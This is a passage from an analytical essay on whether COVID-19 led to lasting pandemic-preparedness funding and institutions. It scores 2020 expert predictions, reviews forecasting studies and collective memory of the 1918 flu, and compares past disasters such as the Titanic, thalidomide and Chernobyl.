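| Ezekiel Emanuel, physician | 19 March 2020 | A shift in where people receive health care, towards remote appointments | Remote appointments stay above their 2019 level | Use fell from its 2020 peak but stayed higher than before | Partly held |
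| Stephen Walt, international relations scholar | 20 March 2020 | No "new era of global cooperation" | A working treaty and shared funding | No country had signed the Pandemic Agreement, and health aid was back at its 2009 level | Held |
| Stephen Walt | 20 March 2020 | Many governments "loath to relinquish" emergency powers | Powers after the emergency | California's emergency lasted almost three years, but at least 26 states weakened health powers | Partly held |
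| Richard Haass, Council on Foreign Relations | 20 March 2020 | "Some modest strengthening of global public health governance" | New binding rules in force | Amended International Health Regulations took effect in 2025 | Held |
| John Ikenberry, international relations scholar | 20 March 2020 | Democracies turn inward at first, then towards a practical internationalism | Cooperation among democracies | Most backed the Pandemic Agreement, but the US left WHO and European donors cut aid | Partly held |
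| Ed Yong, science journalist | 25 March 2020 | A "spike in funding" for virology and vaccine research | Spending in 2020 and 2021 | Governments spent billions on vaccines | Held |
| Ed Yong | 25 March 2020 | COVID-19 might lead to "more radical and lasting change" than earlier outbreaks | Capacities still working | Wastewater monitoring and several new agencies lasted, but OPPR lost its staff | Partly held |
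| Participant in an AI safety discussion | Spring 2020 | If millions died, most people would back more preparedness funding | Majority support for such spending | Millions died, but budget votes are a poor measure of public opinion | Unclear |

Three predictions held, four partly held, four failed and one is unclear. The four that failed were all that the pandemic would change what Americans thought of experts and government, or how much they wanted government to do. The three that held were of a burst of money, a modest reform of the rules, and no transformation of world politics. This pattern is more informative than the totals, although predictions of little change are more easily met than predictions of great change.

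Some of the scores depend on the date or the test. Klinenberg's prediction would have scored better in 2021, when emergency money was reaching state laboratories, and Trauss's 35-year prediction runs until 2055. The test for Mason's prediction is weak because an administration can cut an agency that the public admires. Leaving out most predictions about everyday life probably makes the optimists look worse than they were. For example, Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of *Reason* magazine, expected companies to find it harder to refuse remote work after the pandemic, and many office workers still do some of their work at home.

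The AI safety prediction is hard to score because it was about public opinion, which may not lead to spending. Most people could favour preparedness without caring enough to vote on it or to object when a legislature leaves it out of the budget.

### The $65 billion plan

The clearest test of whether concern would lead to funding came in September 2021, when the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared its ambition to that of the Apollo programme. About $24 billion would go to vaccines and most of the rest to drugs, tests, disease surveillance, laboratories and protective equipment. Its goals were to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat and to produce enough for the whole country within 130 days.

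The plan would have cost an average of $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) cites estimates that COVID-19 would cost the world economy between $16 trillion and $35 trillion by 2025. The entire plan would have cost less than 0.5 per cent of the lower estimate, so it would have been worthwhile if it made even a small difference to the next pandemic.

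The administration first asked Congress for $15 billion for preparedness, as part of its Build Back Better bill on social spending and climate change. The House of Representatives passed a version with less preparedness money, and the bill then died in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed in August 2022, left the preparedness money out. The president had meanwhile requested $81.7 billion over five years, which Congress did not grant either. The spending package of December 2022 created OPPR but did not include the multi-year fund.

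Congress never appropriated the dedicated long-term money at the centre of the plan, even though the request came while more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. The plan still had some effect. Congress kept funding existing preparedness programmes through annual budgets, and in 2023 the administration redirected $5 billion approved during the emergency to better coronavirus vaccines and treatments.

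The preparedness request had been in the same bill as child care, climate and tax proposals, each of which had supporters who would notice its removal. Preparedness had few such supporters when senators needed to shrink the bill. A separate bipartisan bill might have done better, though the one that created OPPR passed partly because it cost so little.

### A forecasting tournament

Twelve predictions chosen after the event cannot show how well experts forecast in general. The two forecasting tournaments in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) can show this, at least for the first year of the pandemic. Social scientists registered their predictions of monthly changes in American society in advance. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or a sample of the public.

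In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 sets of forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams submitted 546 sets for the last six months of that period. Teams could choose which of 12 measures to forecast, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. All teams received the same monthly data going back to January 2017.

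Grossmann and colleagues needed to compare errors on measures with different units, so they scaled each error by how much the measure normally moved:

scaled error = average error of the forecasts ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data

Suppose a measure usually moved by 2 points from one month to the next, and a team's forecasts were wrong by 5 points on average. The team's scaled error is 2.5. A score of 1 means the team's average error was about the same as the error from assuming, in the earlier data, that each month would repeat the last. This was a demanding standard because the earlier data came mostly from calmer times. The researchers also used an easier standard, 1.76, the median score in a large earlier forecasting competition.

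In the first tournament, the scientists' average error was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures and above 1.76 on seven. In the second, it was above 1 on eight and above 1.76 on five. The researchers compared the scientists' forecasts from the first tournament with those of 802 members of the American public who had seen the same data. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four measures, but the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

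The researchers also compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three mechanical rules. One used the historical average, one had the measure move at random from its latest value, and one extended a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one measure, self-reported bias about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five measures, but the straight line had about half their error on political polarisation.

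The first tournament's forecasts had an average scaled error of 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the next six, even though forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead. Many measures had moved sharply when the pandemic began and then started to return towards their old levels, so forecasters who relied on recent history missed the jump but predicted the later levels more accurately. This pattern is a reason to doubt that a sudden change in public attitudes will be permanent, although the study ended in April 2021 and did not measure budgets or institutions.

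### What psychologists told the press

*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 news articles from mid-March to mid-May 2020, in which 213 psychologists made 719 judgements about the pandemic's effects. The psychologists relied heavily on intuition and analogy and only occasionally cited research. More than a quarter of the judgements were outside the speaker's own field.

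The researchers then asked 717 psychological scientists and 394 Americans from the general public whether conditions such as loneliness, trust, depression and violent crime would rise or fall. They had good enough data on ten of these topics to check the answers after six months and a year. On average, the scientists' answers were no better than chance, and neither scientific training nor claimed expertise in the topic improved accuracy.

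In the autumn of 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues also asked 270 scientists and 411 members of the public how things had changed over the previous six months. The scientists again did no better than chance, even though they were now describing the past. This suggests that people did not know which way their own society had moved, which left them in a poor position to say whether the change would last. Yet in a further study, the public expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than most other scientists.

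### What better forecasters attended to

About half of the tournament teams used only theory or intuition, and their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that built past data into their forecasts did modestly better than the public. Simple statistical methods beat complicated ones. Modelling the course of the pandemic did not significantly help, nor did considering alternative ways events might unfold.

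Teams also did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered forecasting competitions before. Confidence made no difference. The advantage of published researchers is consistent with the finding about psychologists, because a publication record is a stricter test of expertise than a person's own claim to have it. These advantages were small, and only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so luck probably decided many of the individual rankings.

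Practice may help because it brings feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* observes that weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, judge their own uncertainty unusually well. It adds that a group of practised forecasters on the website Metaculus appears to have beaten specialists in infectious disease modelling on several questions about COVID-19. A political scientist who predicts the aftermath of a pandemic may wait years for the result and never get to make another such prediction.

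Good forecasters also have to choose the right past data. In Politico's collection, the psychologist Peter Coleman suggested that COVID-19 could reduce American polarisation. He cited a study of 850 long-running conflicts between states, more than three-quarters of which ended within ten years of a major shock. Coleman reasoned from data, an approach that worked in the tournaments, but rivalries between states may be a poor guide to rivalries between parties. He also did not say how many conflicts ended without a shock, so the figure cannot show that shocks helped end them.

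### What was knowable in 2020

In March 2020, the experts Yong interviewed expected a vaccine to take 12 to 18 months. One reached the public less than nine months after his article. No one could have known then that this success would not protect the technology behind it, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to foresee that Kennedy would run HHS.

But the pattern of panic and neglect was already well known, and Yong himself described it, citing anthrax, SARS, influenza and Ebola. He thought COVID-19 might be different because it was disrupting everyone's life, whereas earlier outbreaks had largely spared Americans or affected particular groups. This was reasonable, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 had also affected the whole country, and both led to large new institutions. A forecaster could have expected lasting reform by comparing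 COVID-19 with those events, or another cycle of panic and neglect by comparing it with earlier outbreaks. Nothing known in March 2020 settled which comparison was better, so a careful forecaster would have given serious weight to both.

Some of the political danger was also visible in 2020. Yong noted that Trump was already hinting he might backtrack on social distancing to protect the economy. He also wrote that partisan broadcasters made it hard to predict what lessons Americans would draw. He imagined one future in which Trump blamed China, won a second term and withdrew the country from its alliances, and another in which the country led a global partnership against pandemics. The United States has since left WHO and closed its main aid agency, which is closer to the first future, although Trump lost the 2020 election and returned to office only in 2025.

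By the end of 2020, forecasters had another reason to be cautious about judging future safety by new laws and offices. Patel and Sridhar point out that the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' capacities, had placed the United States first and Britain second for preparedness in 2019. Both countries then suffered very high death tolls. Africa recorded far fewer deaths per person than Europe, although WHO had judged only 15 per cent of African countries adequately prepared. Younger populations and missing death records explain some of that gap. Even so, the index had counted laboratories, plans and laws, but not whether leaders would use them well.

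None of Politico's contributors predicted that voters and legislators would turn against public health authority. Several expected respect for it to revive, and Walt, in *Foreign Policy*, worried that governments would keep too much power. But by mid-April 2020, less than a month after the two magazines published their collections, crowds were protesting stay-at-home orders at several state capitols.

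## How pandemics are remembered and forgotten

Americans protested against pandemic rules long before 2020. Scientific American's *The 1918 Flu Faded in Our Collective Memory* reports that nearly 2,000 people attended a meeting of the Anti-Mask League of San Francisco in 1919, during the influenza pandemic. That pandemic was one of the deadliest events in history, yet a century later few people could give any details of it. If the public can forget a disaster of that size, there may be only a few years after a warning shot to change policy. But people did not simply forget 1918, and those who remember COVID-19 well often disagree about what happened.

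### The "forgotten" pandemic

Nobody knows how many people the 1918 influenza killed. *The "Spanish" Flu and the Pandemic Imaginary* (Honigsbaum, 2023) traces how the estimates changed. In 1920 Britain's Ministry of Health put the worldwide toll at a little over 6 million, so someone who read that figure at the time would have thought the flu had killed fewer people than the First World War. An American review raised the toll to at least 21.6 million in 1927, and a study in 2002 put it at around 50 million, or possibly as many as 100 million. A later analysis revised it down to 17.4 million.

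The historian Alfred Crosby did the most to popularise the idea that Americans forgot the 1918 flu pandemic. His 1976 history, *Epidemic and Peace, 1918*, was retitled *America's Forgotten Pandemic* in 1989. In the book's afterword, *An Inquiry into the Peculiarities of Human Memory*, Crosby (2003) wrote that nothing else had ever killed so many people in so short a time, yet the flu "never inspired awe". He found mentions of the flu in memoirs, but hardly any in American literature or standard history textbooks.

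Crosby offered several explanations for why the 1918 flu was forgotten. It passed quickly, arrived during a war, killed no world leader and did not leave large numbers of visibly disabled survivors to remind people of it. In 1998 he added that, by the time of the flu, people had spent fifty years hearing about the discovery of one germ after another and had come to believe that science was conquering disease.

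*The Re-appearing Shadow of 1918* (Phillips, 2004) adds reasons why historians neglected the 1918 flu. They wrote mainly about politics, and the most influential worked in Europe and North America, where the flu had been relatively mild. Medical historians preferred to write about medicine's victories. Encyclopaedia Britannica published a history of the century so far in 1924 that omitted the pandemic, and the Carnegie Endowment's 208 volumes on the social and economic effects of the war gave it one brief chapter.

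### Private memory and public silence

The historian Guy Beiner, who edited a collection of research on the subject, thinks the word "forgotten" is misleading. In *Reflections on the Past, Present, and Future of Pandemic Memory*, he distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In "social forgetting", people say little about an event in public but keep private and local memories of it. In "cultural forgetting", artists and writers depict the event, but hardly anyone except specialists notices their work.

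There is good evidence that people remembered the 1918 flu privately. In the early 1970s, the writer Richard Collier collected the recollections of more than 1,700 survivors from around the world. Jones (2018), in *What is Forgotten?*, argues that in Canada historians neglected the pandemic but survivors did not forget it. *Entre el olvido y el recuerdo de la pandemia de gripe*, a Spanish review of essays on the subject, describes families who passed their memories down by word of mouth. It also reports that some countries hid flu deaths because, unlike deaths in battle, they were not considered heroic.

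Countries built memorials and set aside days to remember the war dead, but did almost nothing comparable for people who died of influenza. London's Science Museum has thousands of objects directly linked to the First World War and only a handful linked to the flu, according to *Acquiring infection*, an article on how museums collect epidemics.

### Whether forgetting prevented institutions

Governments did create health institutions and laws soon after the 1918 flu, which was a major reason for some of them and a minor reason for others. Canada set up a federal health department in 1919, and South Africa passed a Public Health Act the same year. New Zealand rewrote its health law in 1920, after a royal commission had examined the epidemic. Britain's Ministry of Health also dates from 1919, but politicians had been planning it before the flu arrived. The League of Nations founded a health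 organisation in the early 1920s, largely because typhus was spreading in eastern Europe after the war.

Scientists kept working on influenza while the public said little about it. Honigsbaum describes medical researchers who were ashamed that they had found no effective vaccine or treatment and returned to their laboratories to make amends. In 1933 they discovered that ferrets could catch influenza, which let them study the virus and led to vaccines. By the late 1950s WHO ran an international network of influenza laboratories. *The Forgotten and Unforgotten 'Spanish' Flu of 1918-1919*, in the Brazilian journal História, Ciências, Saúde – Manguinhos, credits the pandemic with a decisive role in promoting WHO's influenza programme.

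Public forgetting did not prevent lasting institutions from forming, although the most relevant one took about thirty years to appear. A few hundred specialists who have a reason to remember a pandemic may do more for preparedness than millions of people who remember only being ill.

### A formula for fading attention

The best-known attempt to measure collective forgetting is *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (2019), by Cristian Candia and colleagues. They divide a society's memory of something into two parts. Communicative memory consists of what people keep alive by talking about it, and it fades quickly. Cultural memory consists of what survives in records such as books and films, and it fades slowly. Some of the first kind turns into the second before it disappears. Total attention is then:

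S(t) = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q) × e^(−(p + r)t) + r × e^(−qt)]

*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), which applies the same model to scientists and inventors, defines the symbols as follows:

- S(t) is the total attention at time t.
- N is the attention at the start, when all of it is communicative.
- p is the rate at which people lose communicative memory altogether.
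- r is the rate at which communicative memory turns into cultural memory.
- q is the rate at which people lose cultural memory.

The remaining symbol, e, is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. Suppose an event starts with 100 units of attention, and that p is 0.5 a year while r and q are both 0.1. The formula becomes:

S(t) = 80 × e^(−0.6t) + 20 × e^(−0.1t)

Of the initial 100 units of attention, 62 remain after one year, 55 of them in conversation. After five years 16 remain, 11 of them in records. After ten years about 8 remain, nearly all in records. This steep fall followed by a long period of low interest roughly matches Downs's issue-attention cycle.

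Candia and colleagues fitted the model to citations of scientific papers and patents, and to online attention to songs, films and biographies. They estimated that communicative memory lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. Communicative memory can also be far shorter. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) used a similar two-part model to study mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. On average, the fast-fading part fell below the lasting part within 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

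None of these data concern disasters, and the model fits the memory of 1918 badly because it only allows attention to fall. Interest in the 1918 flu revived after the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and again with AIDS, bird flu and COVID-19. Phillips reports that nearly 85 per cent of works on the pandemic published by 2004 had appeared after 1975. In March 2020, readers opened the English Wikipedia article on the 1918 flu more than 8.2 million times, according to Scientific American. A new outbreak can evidently revive the memory of an earlier one that was nearly forgotten, although by then it is too late to prepare.

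### Villages and floods

Attention is only a rough guide to what people do. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) examined whether memory of floods affected where people built. They identified seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They then took 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before or the 50 years after one of these floods, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse.

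Fanta and colleagues found that in the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than before it. In the following 25 years, they built about as close to the water as before the flood. The study covers only new settlements, so it does not show existing villages moving uphill and back. The researchers conclude that the memory of a flood protects people only while many witnesses are alive. Chroniclers recorded the floods, but their records seem to have had little effect on where later generations built.

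The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers used the rest of the Czech Republic as a control area, but the same pattern appeared there, with an even larger rise after the floods. They reply that many of the floods also affected that area, which is plausible but leaves them without an unaffected region for comparison. They also checked whether new settlements stood inside mapped flood zones and found no significant overall difference between the periods before and after a flood. They acknowledge that founders may have remembered the danger and decided that living near water was worth the risk.

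That last possibility fits pandemic budgets better than forgetting does. The White House pandemic office lost its last employee in 2025, when everyone involved had lived through the pandemic. If catastrophes kept governments careful for as long as witnesses were alive, the effect of COVID-19 should have lasted until at least the 2040s.

### How people misremember COVID-19

Even recent memories can be wrong, and in different directions. In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (*Nature*, 2023), Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues compared what people said during the pandemic with what they later remembered saying. The paper reports four studies with 10,776 participants in 11 countries.

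For the first study, researchers asked 1,644 German adults in late 2022 to recall the answers they had given to a survey in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. Vaccinated people had rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average on a seven-point scale, but they remembered rating it at 4.30. The error was larger among those who considered being vaccinated an important part of their identity. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with being unvaccinated remembered being less concerned than they had reported. Across the whole sample, people's memory of the risk followed their current view of it more closely than their original answer.

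A second study, of 3,105 people in Germany and Austria, tested two ways to correct these errors. Some participants read about how common biased recall is, and others could improve their chances in a €100 lottery by remembering accurately. Neither measure significantly improved recall. Vaccinated people again overestimated how worried they had been and how much they had avoided contact with others, while unvaccinated people underestimated how much they had trusted the government and scientists.

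In a third study, of 906 vaccinated Germans, half of the participants could win €25 for an accurate answer. The incentive reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers also asked everyone what time of day they had completed the original survey, which nobody has a motive to misremember, and the incentive did not significantly improve those answers. From this difference, they infer that people had been distorting their memories to suit their views. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because one of the tests on the time-of-day question came close to showing an improvement.

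The fourth study surveyed 5,121 new participants in ten countries. The researchers had no earlier answers from these people, so they asked them to estimate how many people in their country had been worried at the start of the pandemic, which is a much rougher measure of memory. Across the project, people with more biased recall tended to judge pandemic policy more extremely, although the correlations in the three German-language studies were modest, at 0.24 to 0.36. Biased recall also correlated with people's intentions to follow the rules in a future pandemic and their desire to punish politicians and scientists. These are correlations, so anger at the government could be distorting people's memories just as easily as the reverse.

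Biased recall makes it harder to agree on lessons because judging a decision fairly requires knowing what people knew and feared at the time. Someone who remembers that everyone was terrified in April 2020 will probably find a school closure that month reasonable, while someone who remembers little fear will see an overreaction. Both can be sincere, and neither will feel that they have changed their mind. The trust surveys of American adults avoid this problem because they recorded answers at the time.

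### Memorials

Memorials can keep a disaster in public view after people stop talking about it. Italy's national day of remembrance is 18 March, the date on which army lorries carried coffins out of Bergamo in 2020. In London, bereaved families painted a red heart for each death on a long wall facing Parliament, and volunteers still repaint the hearts as they fade. Britain has held an official day of reflection each March since 2025.

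The United States has done less nationally. In September 2021 an artist covered part of the National Mall in Washington with more than 600,000 small white flags, but the display lasted only a few weeks. In May 2022, when the American death toll reached a million, President Biden wrote in a proclamation that "to heal, we must remember". Congress has created neither a national memorial nor a day of remembrance.

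People can mourn at the same memorial without agreeing on what should have been done to save the dead, even if some blame lockdowns and others blame the delay in imposing them. This makes memorials easier to agree on than inquiries, but for the same reason they give little guidance to anyone planning for the next pandemic.

### The UK inquiry

A public inquiry tries to establish an agreed account. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, began work in 2022 with legal powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Its evidence includes WhatsApp messages between ministers and officials, and the diary the government's chief scientific adviser kept during the crisis. These records are valuable because people wrote them at the time, before they could misremember events, but the collection is incomplete because some politicians had lost their messages. The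 inquiry also collected accounts from more than 50,000 members of the public, so Britain will have a far better record of private experience than the one Collier assembled in the 1970s.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned mainly for influenza and concentrated on coping with an outbreak instead of preventing its spread. The report made ten recommendations, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body, established by law, to assess and advise on the country's preparedness.

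The government responded in January 2025, within the six months the inquiry had asked for. It promised a national exercise and held one that autumn with ministers and thousands of officials, but it did not commit to creating the independent body. The exercise gave current officials practice, but a permanent body could have reminded later governments of the promise to hold the next one.

In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late" in early 2020. It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also found that ministers might have avoided a lockdown if they had introduced milder measures sooner. Newspapers focused on the 23,000 figure, which critics of lockdowns disputed, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, rejected the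 report's criticisms. The inquiry has given people a shared record to argue from, but they still disagree about what to conclude from it.

### Rival versions

The United States has no such common record. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives spent two years investigating the pandemic, and in December 2024 its Republican majority published a report of more than 500 pages. The report concluded that the virus had probably come from a Chinese laboratory and criticised school closures, mask mandates and social distancing rules. The Democratic members published a separate report that disputed much of this. In April 2025 the White House replaced covid.gov, which had offered information on vaccines and tests, with a page promoting the laboratory theory.

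In 2020 scholars of memory disagreed about how COVID-19 would be remembered. James Wertsch, an anthropologist who studies how nations remember, told Scientific American that "in a matter of a few years, we might forget this". He thought people remember events best as stories with a beginning, a middle and an end, and that a virus makes a poor character. Beiner expected surges of memory followed by lapses, as with the 1918 flu.

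Wertsch was partly right, since COVID-19 has lost most of the public's attention. But forgetting cannot explain the political reaction against public health powers. Specialists could build their laboratories without much opposition after 1918, while the public paid little attention to influenza. Many Americans now remember the specialists as part of the problem during COVID-19, which hinders preparedness more than forgetting does.

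## Disasters that left lasting institutions

Several disasters that killed far fewer people than COVID-19 led to laws and organisations that still work decades later. The best-known examples are a biased sample, because people remember the reforms that succeeded. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 also alarmed the world, but governments agreed to much less after them.

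### The Titanic and safety at sea

The *Titanic* hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic on its first voyage and sank on 15 April 1912. More than 1,500 of the 2,240 people aboard died (Johnson 2026, *Coast Guard's International Ice Patrol*). A British inquiry under Lord Mersey, a judge, blamed the ship's speed, since other ships had warned of ice ahead. The rules were also at fault, because British law set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage and the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size. The ship's lifeboats had room for about half the people on board, which was more than the law required. Another ship, the *Californian*, was close enough that it might have helped, but its only radio operator had gone to bed.

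The safety measures adopted after the Titanic sank needed no new technology. Ships could carry more lifeboats and keep someone at the radio all night, and governments could send patrols to look for ice. The US Navy began a patrol within weeks of the sinking. The Navy could not spare the ships in 1913, so the Revenue Cutter Service, a forerunner of the Coast Guard, took over.

In January 1914, delegates from 13 countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in London. It required a lifeboat place for everyone on board, continuous radio watches on the larger classes of ship, and an international ice patrol, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. The Maritime Executive's *The History of the International Ice Patrol* argues that governments probably could not have reached such an agreement at the time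 without the Titanic disaster.

Only five countries ratified the treaty, and the First World War kept it from coming into force in July 1915 as planned (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012, *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*). Governments negotiated a new version in 1929, which took effect in 1933, 21 years after the sinking. The Pandemic Agreement could still recover from its delay in the same way. But the earlier delay did less harm, because each country could require lifeboats on its own ships and the Americans could run the ice patrol without a treaty. By contrast, a country with no vaccine factory cannot carry out a vaccine-sharing scheme alone.

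Some of the national rules had bad side effects. A 1915 American law required more lifeboats, and the owners of the *Eastland*, an already unstable Great Lakes excursion ship, added boats and rafts to its upper decks that summer. Weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people.

SOLAS now has 168 member countries, whose ships make up 99 per cent of the world's merchant fleet. Since the 1974 version, amendments have taken effect on a set date unless enough countries object, and governments have updated the treaty many times, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, from the UN's shipping agency, IMO.

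The ice patrol also survives, under both the treaty and US law. Its purpose is undisputed, but after more than a century it still could not count on having the equipment it needed. In 2025, when 250 icebergs drifted into the transatlantic shipping lanes, the International Ice Patrol had no dedicated aircraft. It tracked the icebergs almost entirely by satellite, had trouble finding those less than 20 metres long, and extended its danger zones to compensate. It called this a "degraded reconnaissance posture" and concluded that it would need aircraft for several more years. It reported no collisions.

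### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 babies, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with agency historian John Swann. Many were born with hands or feet growing directly from the shoulders or hips.

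In late 1961, a German paediatrician and an Australian obstetrician independently traced the birth defects to thalidomide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had been refusing to approve the drug since 1960 because she found the evidence of safety poor. The American applicant, Richardson-Merrell, had complained to her superiors. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company had also given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 Americans took the drug. No law required the doctors to keep records, so estimates of how many of these patients were pregnant range from 207 to more than 600. The FDA identified 17 affected babies in the country, and in about seven of these cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

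Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress to strengthen the FDA. He had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, and a former drug company executive had testified that some products did not work at all. The industry, the American Medical Association and members of Kefauver's own party opposed the bill. In July 1962, with the bill in trouble, his staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*. President Kennedy signed the bill into law in October.

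Sceptics can reasonably say that thalidomide only sped up a reform that was already under way. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that Kefauver's original bill lacked support in the Senate and that a heavily revised version passed because of the tragedy. Congress removed most of the provisions on prices, Kefauver's main concern. It kept the requirement that companies prove a drug works, which had little to do with thalidomide, since the drug was an effective sedative and the existing safety law had already let Kelsey keep it off the market.

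The objection is right about where the ideas came from, but the bill might well have died without the disaster, so "speeded up" may understate the disaster's effect. Other parts of the law did respond to the disaster. Companies now had to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, doctors had to keep records, and patients had to consent. The FDA also had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas under the old law an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act in time.

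Comparing countries also shows how much it mattered that Congress already had a bill waiting. West Germany had thousands of children harmed by thalidomide but did not pass a comprehensive law requiring proof of effectiveness until 1976. The United States had 17 and acted within a year of the discovery, so the amount of harm did not determine the response. American drug law had changed this way before. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress passed a stalled bill requiring companies to show that their drugs were safe.

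The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it, Tantibanchachai reports. The law was meant to block useless drugs, and some of those it kept off the market probably were useless, but others might have helped patients.

The law still requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, but the FDA is changing how it applies that requirement. For decades the agency normally expected two good trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would usually be enough, and former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Draft guidance in June added that other evidence would have to support the single trial. Congress had already allowed this, and the statute has not changed, as Arnold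 & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains. The change may bring good drugs to patients sooner, but it also means that an agency can alter the protection a law gives without Congress amending it.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission blamed poorly trained operators, confusing controls, and a regulator that focused too much on equipment and too little on the people running it.

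After the Three Mile Island accident, the US government tightened its rules, and in December 1979 the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. It grades each plant and shares the results among the companies' chief executives. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies had a strong motive to police one another, since another accident anywhere in the country could have closed all their plants.

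No treaty followed the accident. Americans could correct the failures at home, and no other country had been harmed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body with members from both Cold War blocs, did some useful preparatory work. It began sending inspectors to plants when governments invited them, and in 1984 and 1985 it published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries deal with them.

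On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths run from thousands to tens of thousands. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and resettled more than 200,000 others later. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, but later investigations put more weight on the reactor's design. Foreign governments were angriest about the secrecy, because the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April.

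On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The drafters could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, and the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency. Chatham House partly credits the IAEA for providing a place to negotiate. Building a new forum during the Cold War would probably have taken years.

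The speed is less impressive given how little the conventions required. Notifying neighbouring countries of an accident is a small burden for a government, and neither convention made any reactor safer. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The Pandemic Agreement is harder to agree on than either 1986 convention because it places demands on vaccine manufacturers.

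Plant operators also copied INPO internationally, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants on both sides of the former Iron Curtain. Both organisations still exist, and operators pay for them, so they do not depend on a legislature's annual budget. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Fewer breakdowns explain part of that improvement, though changes in the electricity market also gave owners reasons to run their plants better.

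Peer inspection can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's thick steel lid. Neither the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nor the federal regulator had noticed.

### Fukushima, a weaker response

The tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Roughly 150,000 people left their homes. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 safety convention to cover improvements to existing reactors. Other governments resisted, and in 2015 they settled for a declaration with no legal force.

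Three differences from Chernobyl probably explain this. Much of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. The 1986 conventions had already dealt with the easiest problem, getting governments to report accidents promptly, and Japan informed the IAEA on the first day. The remaining reforms would have been costly, because governments would have had to make companies rebuild old plants.

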